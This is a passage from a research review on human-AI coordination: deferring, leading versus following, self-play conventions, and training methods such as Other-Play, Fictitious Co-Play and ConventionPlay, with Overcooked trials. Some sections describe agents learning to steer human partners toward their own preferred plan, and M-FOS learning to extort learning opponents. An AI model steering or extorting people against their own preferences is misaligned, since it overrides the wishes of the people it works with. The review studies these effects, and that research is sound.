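Researchers on "learning to defer" study a one-off version of this choice, in which an AI either classifies a case itself or passes it to a person. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely than the AI to be right about the case, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out. If an AI is 80% sure that a scan shows no fracture, and a doctor is right about 90% of similar scans, the AI should pass the scan to the doctor, even if the AI is more accurate overall. Unlike the cooks in the two-dish kitchen, the AI and the doctor do not have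 to match each other's choices, so the AI has no convention to follow or change.

When an AI hands the whole decision to a person, it can waste what it knows. In a simplified version of a task from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the right answer is a two-digit code made of 0s and 1s. The AI sees only the first digit, the person sees only the second, and each guesses 0 for the digit they can't see. Both are wrong when the code is 11, so even if the right one answered every time, they would get only three of the four possible codes. If they shared their digits, they would get all four.

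### Whether the AI should go first

The order in which the two work can also matter. In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulated two searchers that work through a series of small decisions, each of which turns out well or badly. A searcher's next result is good if good results have at least half the total weight among its recent ones. The "human" searcher gives more weight to its latest results, while the "AI" searcher weights them all equally. After three good results and then two bad ones, the good results have 3/5 of the AI's total weight, so its next result is good. If the human's weights run from 1 for the oldest result to 5 for the newest, the good results have only (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 0.4, of the total, so its next result is bad.

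Sen and Jakkaraju compared three arrangements of a human and an AI searcher, in which the two worked in parallel, the AI went first, or the human went first. The searcher that went second started from some of the first one's results. The highest scores came when the human went first and did well. The average score in that case was higher than the best score with the AI first.

This finding holds only when the human does well. When the human did badly, the AI continued the run of failures and did slightly worse than an AI that ignored the past and chose at random. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that much of this follows from the rule they gave the AI, which prolongs whatever run it inherits. A good start by the human also raises the joint score directly, because the human's results make up half of it. The simulated AI cannot tell a good start from a bad one, so someone else would have to judge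 the human's work before deciding who goes first. Some robots judge this themselves and take back the lead when the person performs poorly.

Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the idea on records of 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions. They fitted models to the earlier half of the deals and used them to predict how share prices reacted to the later half. In one approach, a human expert first chose the variables and an algorithm then refined the model. In the other, the algorithm searched all the variables first. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted the later deals better than the algorithm-first model, but the differences were small, and none of the models did better than predicting the past average.

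### Who is suited to lead

By the account so far, the better-informed or more reliable partner should decide. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) argues that a leader and a follower must also meet four conditions to work well together, using a theatre director and an actor as its example. Both must have a stake in the result, and each must suit their role. The follower must carry out reasonable and ethical instructions competently and with due respect. The leader must earn trust, partly by taking responsibility for hard decisions.

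An AI easily meets some of the conditions for a follower, since it works quickly and doesn't tire. But a good follower also refuses illegal or unethical orders. Designers can build in these refusals, though users can often get around them, and people disagree about what an AI should refuse. Milli and colleagues give a different reason for disobedience, since their robot disobeys to give the person what they want, while a follower with ethical limits sometimes has to refuse what the person wants.

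Leading raises a harder problem. If authority requires moral responsibility, and an AI cannot be morally responsible, then nobody has a duty to obey an AI's instructions. Earp and colleagues leave open whether this is so, but they expect people to defer to capable AI systems anyway. Students with a skilful AI teacher might come to feel they ought to hand in their homework when it tells them to. So an AI could end up leading without anyone having decided that it should.

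Researchers who work on assistive robots usually recommend keeping the person in charge of goals and major decisions while the AI handles the details. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) defends this arrangement partly by arguing that AI systems lack common sense and a detailed understanding of human values. That argument weakens as AI improves. The paper's other reasons, that someone must be accountable and that people need to feel in control of their own actions, don't depend on how capable the AI is.

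Control does not have to belong entirely to one side. Farhadi and colleagues describe robots that blend the two sides' commands,

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_AI,

where α runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for full AI control. The robot can raise α as it becomes more confident about what the person is trying to do, so its help increases gradually instead of starting at a threshold like Horvitz's. Blending works when a compromise between the two commands is also a reasonable action. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the AI steers right, the average goes straight into it.

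## Simulation: how training produces partners that follow

Most AI agents for games like Overcooked and Hanabi learn by reinforcement learning. They play the game many times, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Whether an agent learns to follow or lead depends on the partners it practises with, because the algorithm doesn't specify either role.

### How self-play creates private conventions

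In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent. In the lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever. A new agent pulls every lever about equally often, but its network starts with random settings, so it might choose lever 7 in 12% of games and lever 3 in only 9%. Its copy has the same bias, so lever 7 succeeds more often than lever 3, and training makes both copies more likely to pull it. This raises lever 7's success rate further, and the bias grows until both copies always pull it. A second training run with different random settings might settle on lever 3.

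A cross-play matrix exposes these private conventions. Researchers train several agents separately and pair each one with every other. The entry in row i and column j is the average score of agent i with agent j, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other entries show how agents score with partners they didn't train with. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) includes such a matrix for a guessing game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal to Bob by turning on a light, which loses no points. The matrix for ten self-play agents looked like a checkerboard, with 10 in about half the entries and −10 in the others, because the light meant a dog to some agents and a cat to others.

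The gap can be just as large in a full-sized game. In the Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play Hanabi through self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

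A self-play agent can keep following its own plan when a human partner does something different. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in Overcooked that uses a single pot. When the person fills the other pots, the agent keeps waiting for soup from its own. In effect it leads, since it commits to its plan and relies on the partner to match it, but it has never learned to detect when the partner does something else.

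### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-Play prevents many private conventions by using the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and scores unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

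During training, each player sees its own random relabelling of every game. If one player hints red, the other may see a hint of blue, so the pair cannot give red a secret meaning. In the lever game, the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stays the same under every relabelling.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable, the score was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. The designer has to supply the list of symmetries, and agents can still learn conventions that do not depend on them. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

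Off-Belief Learning goes further by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed reference strategy, and that all future actions will come from the strategy it is learning. If the reference strategy is random, the agent infers nothing about what its partner knows from the partner's choices, so it takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green.

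In the guessing game, Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can take 0.5 instead of guessing. If he treats the light as random, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. The agents learned this strategy in every run and scored 5 with strangers as well as with themselves. If Alice had also assumed that Bob's future actions would be random, showing him the pet would have been pointless, and she would have ended the game.

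Researchers can repeat the process, using the strategy from one level as the reference for the next. A level-two agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, so it can infer more from them. In Hanabi, level one scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level four scored 24.10 and 23.76. The cross-play scores are close to the self-play scores because each reference strategy leads to a single solution. Hu and colleagues proved this only for turn-based games. When two players act simultaneously and only once, there is no past action to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play.

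These methods help agents work with unfamiliar partners trained in the same way, but they do not teach an agent to work out which convention a particular partner uses. Other-Play agents for Hanabi tend to hint by number. They averaged 22.81 points with another number-hinting agent and 4.05 with one that hinted by colour. Level-four Off-Belief Learning agents scored 14.46 with the same number-hinting partner and 21.78 with the colour-hinting one.

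### Training against many partners

Another approach keeps the conventions and trains one agent to cope with many of them. The best-known version is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, changing only the random starting settings, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from novices to experts.

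They then stopped these partners from learning and trained a new agent to get the highest average score with all of them. Strouse and colleagues describe this agent as "prepared to follow the lead of human partners", and people worked better with it than with a self-play agent.

When the agent trained with novices as well as fully trained partners, rather than with fully trained partners alone, the average number of soups it delivered per game with a human proxy rose from 4.7 to 10.6. With an untrained partner that acted at random, the average rose from 1.0 to 8.6. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further gain.

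Random starting settings may still produce many similar partners, so later methods force more variety, some by varying what the partners do. TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, rewards partners for producing different sequences of events. MEP, from Zhao and colleagues, rewards variety in the partners' actions. It averages the probabilities the partners give each action and measures the entropy, or spread, of that average. The entropy is 0 if two partners both always turn left, and log 2, or about 0.69, if one always turns left and the other always turns right. It is also log 2 if each partner tosses a coin to choose a direction, so a high score can come from random behaviour as well as from distinct conventions.

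Other methods train partners that differ in whom they work well with. Sriraman and colleagues describe LIPO and CoMeDi as looking for strategies that work well in self-play but badly with one another. BRDiv, from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022), trains each partner together with its own best response. It favours sets in which each best response scores well with its own partner and poorly with the others. Two partners who walk to the same place by different routes add little to such a set, because the same response suits both.

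### Why fixed partners produce followers

Suppose the AI in the two-dish example trains with frozen partners, some of whom always make the 20-point dish and some the 30-point dish. In a ten-round game with a partner who always makes the 20-point dish, following earns 200 points and a two-round probe earns 160, because the partner never switches. Training therefore makes the AI less likely to probe. If it later meets a person who would switch 80% of the time, a probe would earn 224 points on average, but the AI has learned not to try one.

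A frozen partner can still react, for instance by stepping around an agent that blocks its way. But it learned the task with copies of itself that used the same convention, so its training didn't require it to learn another. Sriraman and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with such partners "defers unconditionally". In their matching game, most existing methods produced agents that adopted even the worst convention within one to three steps.

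This habit can cause trouble even when every convention is equally good. In a simulated manufacturing task, agents trained against LIPO and MEP populations scored 74 and 79 on a normalised scale with partners that kept to a fixed convention, but only 8 and 18 with partners that adapted, because each side kept waiting for the other to commit. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play fell only from 90 to 83, perhaps because practice with weak partners had taught it to start work without waiting. Such an agent can take the initiative and still give up its plan as soon as the partner does something different.

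Newer methods often keep the same assumption. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train an agent to switch between learned skills to suit its partner, but the partner's strategy stays fixed throughout each game.

### Scoring well while ignoring the partner

An agent trained with a varied population of partners may not even learn to follow. Rahman and colleagues describe two players who score only if they go to the same landmark, A or B. If every training partner goes to A, each by a different route, the agent can get the maximum score by always going to A without looking at its partner. It then fails with anyone who goes to B. It learns to watch its partner only if some of the training partners go to B.

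An agent trained to maximise its average score can also neglect some partners. Games with easy partners bring in most of the points, so the agent may improve with them but not with the hard ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose hard partners more often. With three partners, the simplest version of their rule uses the hardest in half of the practice games, the next in a third and the easiest in a sixth.

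Watching the partner may be hard to learn, even when it would lead to a higher score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and scores 0 if he declines to guess. He learns the right number after each round. If Alice uses a consistent code, Bob can decline the first time he sees each signal and guess correctly from then on, scoring at least 12 points. But there are 24 possible codes, and Bob has to remember what each signal meant. As the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them tended to learn one strategy that did tolerably with everyone.

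### Methods that adapt more finely

Ni and colleagues avoid this compromise by training several specialists. They first group the training partners by how well they play together. If two pairs each score 200 in self-play and 50 when they exchange partners, their similarity is (50 + 50)/(200 + 200) = 0.25. They then train one specialist for each group, as a best response to the partners in it. During a game, the agent predicts what its partner will do next, such as fetch an onion, and uses the specialist for the group that this most resembles. In Overcooked, this did as well as or better than a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. All the test partners were simulated. Each specialist still responds to fixed partners, so the method makes the agent better at recognising whom to follow but gives it no reason to lead.

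*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates varied training partners by penalising them for coming near certain situations, such as standing on a particular square, so that they have to find another way to finish the task. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing what is blocked. In one task, four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with state blocking scored 957 in cross-play, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play and 77 for self-play, although all three scored above 980 with their own copies. In the counter-passing kitchen in Overcooked, the cross-play scores were 168, 107 and 32 respectively. The choice of what to block matters, because a partner that cannot pick up a plate, for example, is little use for practice.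 When the researchers chose blocked situations without regard to their importance, the method's score in that kitchen fell from 168 to 119.

Some tasks give strangers nothing to agree on in advance. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) had two agents each pick one of five cards, scoring 1 if they chose the same one. Unlike the lever game, this one has no odd card out. Self-play agents did no better than chance with strangers, and Other-Play agents did no better than chance even with their own copies.

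The researchers then gave each agent a map of where its partner's network was attending, and trained it to attend to the objects its partner would attend to next. The agents converged on a card over seven rounds of pointing, and they matched 82% of the time with partners they had not trained with. Neither agent had a fixed role as leader or follower. In a kitchen from OvercookedV2 where only one cook knows the recipe, the method scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play. It is an open question whether the method would work with people, since a designer would have to estimate a person's attention map, perhaps from eye movements.

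### What simulated partners cannot show about people

Zhao and colleagues proved that an agent will achieve a minimum score with a person if at least one partner in its training population behaves almost exactly as that person does. Simulation alone cannot establish whether the population includes such a partner. High cross-play scores are weak evidence that it does, because they come from agents that trained in the same way. In Hanabi, level-four Off-Belief Learning agents scored 23.76 with one another but averaged 16.76 with a bot trained on human games. When Kang and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents with 40 people, scores were generally lower than between AI agents. They attribute this to differences in the players' experience.

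A human proxy is closer to a person, but it learns from limited data. Strouse and colleagues collected five games between people for each kitchen and used half of this data to train their test proxy. Such a proxy imitates how people played with other people. If the recorded players rarely had a partner who tried to move them to a different plan, the proxy's reaction to an AI that tries this is weak evidence of whether a person would follow.

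Simulated partners also have no reasons for preferring a plan except those a designer gives them. Ni and colleagues gave each training partner random bonus rewards, which produced different habits, and the penalties in state blocking have a similar effect. But a person who avoids the onions may dislike them, may not have noticed them, or may be leaving them for the AI. A simulated partner can reproduce the behavior in all three cases, but only the person who hadn't noticed the onions would be likely to welcome a change of plan.

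## Simulation: how training produces partners that probe and steer

An agent gains nothing by steering fixed partners, so researchers who want an agent that steers have to make steering worthwhile. Some add a bonus for influencing the partner. Others add up the score over many rounds, so that influencing the partner now can raise the score later. Sriraman and colleagues keep the ordinary score and change the training partners instead.

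### Rewarding influence itself

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what other agents did. Each agent's reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, c is the influence bonus, and α and β are weights. With one partner, the bonus is

c = Σ p(b | a) log [p(b | a) / p(b)],

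summed over the partner's possible moves b. Here p(b | a) is the probability that the partner chooses b after the agent's actual move a, and p(b) is the average probability of b over all the moves the agent might have made.

Suppose the AI in the two-dish kitchen starts each dish half the time, and its partner makes the same dish as the AI 90% of the time. The partner then makes each dish half the time overall, so the bonus is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A partner who ignores the AI gives a bonus of 0. But a partner who makes the other dish 90% of the time also gives a bonus of 0.37, even though the pair fails nine times in ten. The bonus depends only on how much the AI's choice changes the partner's behaviour, so influence for its own sake need not help the task.

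In the games that Jaques and colleagues chose, groups of agents with the bonus collected more apples in total than groups without it. Each agent kept its own score rather than sharing one with the group. In one game, an agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movement that an apple was nearby, even if they couldn't see it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also influence others in ways that do not help them.

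They consider this less likely when the influence comes through messages, since a listener trained only on its own game reward has no reason to act on a useless message. The agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that sends false messages then loses its influence.

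The method also requires an estimate of what the partner would have done if the agent had moved differently. In the simplest version, the agent moves first and reads the probabilities from the partner's network. In a later version, it learns to predict the partner's moves by watching them, and it receives the bonus only when the partner is in view. An AI working with a person would also have to learn to predict moves by watching, and if its predictions were wrong, it would receive the bonus for influence it didn't have.

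### Learning how a partner changes between rounds

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, a method that rewards the agent for its total task score over many rounds, with no bonus for influence. LILI assumes that the partner keeps one hidden strategy throughout a round, then changes it in a predictable way that depends on what happened. One network uses the last round to predict the partner's next strategy, and the agent chooses its actions to suit that prediction. Because later rounds also count, the agent can gain by accepting a worse result now if this leads the partner to a more useful strategy.

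In one simulation, the agent had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one way if the agent finished the round inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. An agent optimized only for the current round chased the target. The LILI agent learned to stop short of the target or overshoot it, which kept the target close to where the agent started.

Xie and colleagues also tried LILI on a robot that played air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from where the first had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning method. The researchers gave a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI drew 41% of the shots there, while a version that ignored future rounds drew about a third. LILI was steering an opponent, which gained nothing from it. The steering also didn't carry over to people, because LILI had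 learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when human shots were imperfect. Only the version that ignored future rounds played a human expert, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots.

Keeping track of a partner who changes often is difficult, so Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, reward the agent for making its partner predictable. They give the example of two volleyball players who both hesitate when the ball lands between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to go for it. Their method, SILI, uses the reward

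(1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward,

where the stability reward is higher the less the partner's estimated strategy changes from one round to the next. In one simulation, the agent did best with β between about 0.4 and 0.8. Below that, it didn't learn to keep the partner stable, and with β close to 1 it neglected the task.

Stability, like influence, has little value in itself. If the partner always makes the 20-point dish while the AI always makes the 30-point one, the partner is perfectly stable and the pair scores nothing. SILI assumes that the agent can keep the partner's strategy fixed, and that at least one strategy it can fix is as good as any other the partner could use. Most of Wang and colleagues' simulations met the second assumption by making all the partner's strategies equally good.

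Both methods also assume that every partner changes according to the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) dropped this assumption and tested the result with 18 people. A robot pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, who stacked them into a tower. Only the robot had the desired order. By choosing which block to place closest, it could influence the tower without asking. The researchers told one group to build from the top down, one from the middle out and one from the ends in. Over 35 towers, the RILI robot learned to get the desired order from all three groups, while a SILI robot's results kept fluctuating. The SILI robot often left the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them more or less at random.

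This is evidence that a robot can learn to steer people who respond by a fairly regular rule. The participants had no reason to prefer one tower to another and responded by rules the researchers had given them, so it isn't evidence that people would accept a different plan from the one they wanted.

### Shaping what a partner learns

Other methods try to influence how a partner learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected score given the partner's current strategy θ₂. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, which instead tries to increase

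V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner will make in its next learning step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a strategy that teaches the partner something useful.

One test of LOLA used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone scores 0, and the other scores −3. Two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, because defecting scores higher whatever the other is currently doing. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move. Defecting then brings retaliation, so the partner learns to cooperate.

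LOLA needs the partner's goals and strategy, or an estimate of the strategy. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner that improves its own score in small steps, which is false when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which does not need a model of how the partner learns. M-FOS treats each complete game as one move in a longer game, and its reward is its total score over all the games in which the partner is learning. It finds by trial and error which strategies lead the partner to learn behaviour that raises this total. But as Sriraman and colleagues point out, it has to practise with the same partner many times, resetting the partner's learning each time, which is impossible with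 a person.

M-FOS learned to extort ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma. It took the larger share while cooperating remained its partner's best option. This can't happen in a task where both players share one score, but it could happen with a person whose interests differ from what the AI is scored on.

### ConventionPlay: partners who can change, within limits

LILI, SILI and the shaping methods work over many rounds or games with the same partner. ConventionPlay, from Sriraman and colleagues, trains an agent to steer a stranger within a single game and rewards it only for the task score.

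Training starts with 30 or 40 agents that have each learned one convention through self-play. These are the level-0 partners. The researchers use a cross-play matrix to find out which of them share a convention. Suppose that four agents play ten rounds in the two-dish kitchen, with these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
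| **C** | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

A and B have the same row, so they belong to one convention, and C and D belong to another. Real rows are rarely identical, so a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. Sriraman and colleagues also tried matrix factorisation. This method estimates how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and what each convention is worth, then adjusts the estimates until they reproduce the scores. For both methods, the researchers set the number of conventions in advance.

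The groups also help correct an uneven population. If self-play finds one convention much more often than the rest, an agent gets little practice with the rare ones. To fix this, the researchers can pick a convention at random and then a partner who uses it. In a matching game designed to produce this imbalance, the change raised scores by up to 40%.

The level-1 partners can adapt, but only within a limited set of conventions. To create each partner, the researchers choose at least two conventions, but not all of them, and train an agent to respond as well as possible to level-0 partners that use them. The final, level-2 agent trains with both level-0 and level-1 partners.

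This agent has to probe because adaptive partners are limited in which conventions they can use. If they could use every convention, the agent would only need to try the best one, and anyone who didn't take it up would be a fixed-convention partner. With limits, a partner who can't use the best convention might still be able to use the second best.

Suppose three dishes earn 10, 20 and 30 points a round, and the game lasts 20 rounds. The partner starts with the 10-point dish and switches to whatever the AI made in the previous round, if able to make it. The AI makes the 30-point dish in rounds 1 and 2, because the partner can't respond before round 2. If the partner switches in round 2, the pair earns 19 × 30 = 570 points. If not, the AI makes the 20-point dish in rounds 3 and 4. If the partner can make that dish, they switch in round 4 and the pair earns 17 × 20 = 340. If the partner can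 make only the 10-point dish, the AI switches to it in round 5 and the pair earns 16 × 10 = 160.

Following from the start would have earned the AI 200 with any of these partners. Trying only the 30-point dish before following would have earned 180 with the fixed-convention partner, 20 more than with both probes. It would also have earned 180 with the partner who could make the 20-point dish, but that is 160 less than with both probes. Without limited partners in training, the AI would have no reason to make the second probe.

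### How well ConventionPlay works

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three two-player tasks. In the matrix game, the players choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score only if they match. In the rendezvous task, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and they learn its reward only when both arrive. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five manufacturing routes. Only the player holding the object can work on it, and changing tools takes time, so the other player should be preparing the next tool. Each task had versions with equal, partly unequal and fully unequal payoffs.

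There were also three kinds of test partner. The first kept to one convention. The second had learned to adapt within a limited set, like the level-1 training partners. The third followed hand-written rules. In the matrix game, for example, this partner repeated a default action until the agent played another action in its set, then switched to that action permanently. These partners are a harder test because their behaviour could differ from anything in training.

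The table gives average scores when payoffs are fully unequal, for the clustering version of ConventionPlay and the best of the other methods. The maximum score in the task is 100, which many limited partners can't reach. SyKLRBR also trains agents in levels, but doesn't limit its adaptive partners to particular sets of conventions.

| Task | Test partners | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
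| Matrix game | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Matrix game | Trained, adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 (CoMeDi) |
| Matrix game | Hand-written, adaptive | 17.2 | 15.9 (SyKLRBR) |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Rendezvous | Trained, adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Rendezvous | Hand-written, adaptive | 36.6 | 27.9 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 (SyKLRBR) |
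| Task-Relay | Trained, adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Task-Relay | Hand-written, adaptive | 58.6 | 24.8 (Fictitious Co-Play) |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise ConventionPlay's results with unequal payoffs as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. The individual results vary more widely. In the table, the gain over the best other method ranges from 8% in the matrix game to well over 200% in Task-Relay. With fixed partners and partly unequal payoffs in Task-Relay, ConventionPlay scored 74.3, about 9% below SyKLRBR's 81.3.

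Across all the payoff versions, a method other than ConventionPlay scored highest in seven of the nine tests with fixed partners. Other methods also scored highest in four of the six tests with adaptive partners and equal payoffs. With hand-written partners in Task-Relay, for instance, Fictitious Co-Play scored 76.9 and ConventionPlay 70.8. When every convention is worth the same, probing can't find a better one. When payoffs were unequal, one of the two versions of ConventionPlay scored highest in all twelve tests with adaptive partners.

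The researchers checked whether the agent was probing by pairing it with partners that always chose the least valuable action in the matrix game. ConventionPlay tried other actions for 3–6 steps before giving way, compared with 1–3 for most other methods. They also tested partners that adapted for a set number of steps and then stopped. Probing lowered the score slightly if the partner stopped early, but ConventionPlay's advantage grew the longer the partner kept adapting.

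The largest gains came in Task-Relay, where agents that learned to follow, such as those trained with LIPO and MEP, tend to deadlock. ConventionPlay learned to commit first because it trained with partners that wait. With equal payoffs and the trained adaptive partners, Fictitious Co-Play did as well as ConventionPlay, so avoiding deadlock doesn't require ConventionPlay. But with fully unequal payoffs, Fictitious Co-Play's average fell to 14.5, and its results varied greatly between training runs.

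An agent trained to lead followers may do worse with another leader. In an earlier version of the study, Sriraman and colleagues also paired agents with copies of themselves. In the matrix game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay reached 60% of the best possible score with its copy, while SyKLRBR reached 92%. The researchers do not explain the difference, but two agents probing at the start would often fail to coordinate.

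### Would it work with people?

No people took part in the ConventionPlay experiments, although Biswas and colleagues did use human players to test NestRL, which also trains with adaptive partners. The ConventionPlay tasks had between five and eight conventions, and the researchers knew how many there were. In a real kitchen or office, conventions may overlap, and nobody has a list of them. More conventions would also take longer to probe, and a person might lose patience or stop adapting before the AI reached one they could both use.

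The agents could also learn in training how good each convention was, so they only had to probe for what the partner could do. With a person, an agent may also need to find out whether the convention it prefers is better.

The simulated partners refuse a convention only because they can't use it, but a person may refuse one because they prefer another. If that person gives in to the probing, the score rises, and this counts as a success under the training method.

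## Experiments with people in Overcooked and similar games

People may miss, misread or ignore an AI partner's attempts to lead, and tests with simulated partners show little about how often this happens. Several research groups have therefore tested their agents with human players, mostly in Overcooked, where both players receive the same score. Some of these agents had learned to adapt to whoever they played with, and others to influence their partners' actions.

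### Agents that fit in with people

Carroll and colleagues began with the success of self-play in competitive games such as Go, where an agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In one of their examples, the agent expects to earn 3 points but earns 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the same expectation can lower the score. The agent makes a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the person does something else and the pair earns 1.

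To train an agent to play with people, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings, then trained an agent with this imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it in tests as a human proxy, or stand-in for a person. Self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with the first imitator scored much higher with the proxy than they did.

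With real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of them. Carroll and colleagues attributed the gain to the agent adapting to how the person played. The imitator was much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the proxy, so even a poor model of people was useful for training. Such a model was less useful to an agent that planned its moves around the imitator's exact predictions, because that agent and the proxy could get stuck when the predictions were wrong.

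The Fictitious Co-Play agent learned without human data, by playing with self-play agents saved at several stages of training. Strouse and colleagues compared it with agents trained by self-play, agents from a group of 32 that learned together, and agents trained with a model that imitates people, as in Carroll and colleagues' approach. They recruited 114 people online, and each person played in several kitchens with agents from every training method, in random order. After every two games, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

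Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher with people than all three other agents, and people strongly preferred it. Training with a varied set of artificial partners therefore prepared an agent better than training with one imitation of a person. However, the imitation had learned from very few recorded games, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The preference is also hard to interpret, because people may have liked having a partner that followed them or may have liked scoring more points.

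Most of these agents had trained in the same kitchens where they later played with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a self-play agent in many computer-generated kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that this agent worked well with people even though it had only played with copies of itself. But when Jha and colleagues also varied the partners, standard training methods gave poor results.

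Zhang and colleagues combined the two in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then trained a new agent with these 18 saved partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Because the partner's next move changes the kitchen, the agent could predict well only by anticipating the partner. Without the prediction task, agents from separate training runs scored clearly lower when paired with one another.

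Training with varied partners still mattered in a simple foraging game. Two players scored only if they both went to the same one of two locations and stayed there. With an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar locations, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as CECP. Its self-play agents had formed private conventions despite practicing in many settings.

In the human trial, 73 people were each assigned one of two Overcooked kitchens and played one 200-step game there with each of six agents, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. When rating CECP, people also agreed more with the statement "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and less with statements that the agent got in their way or was frustrating.

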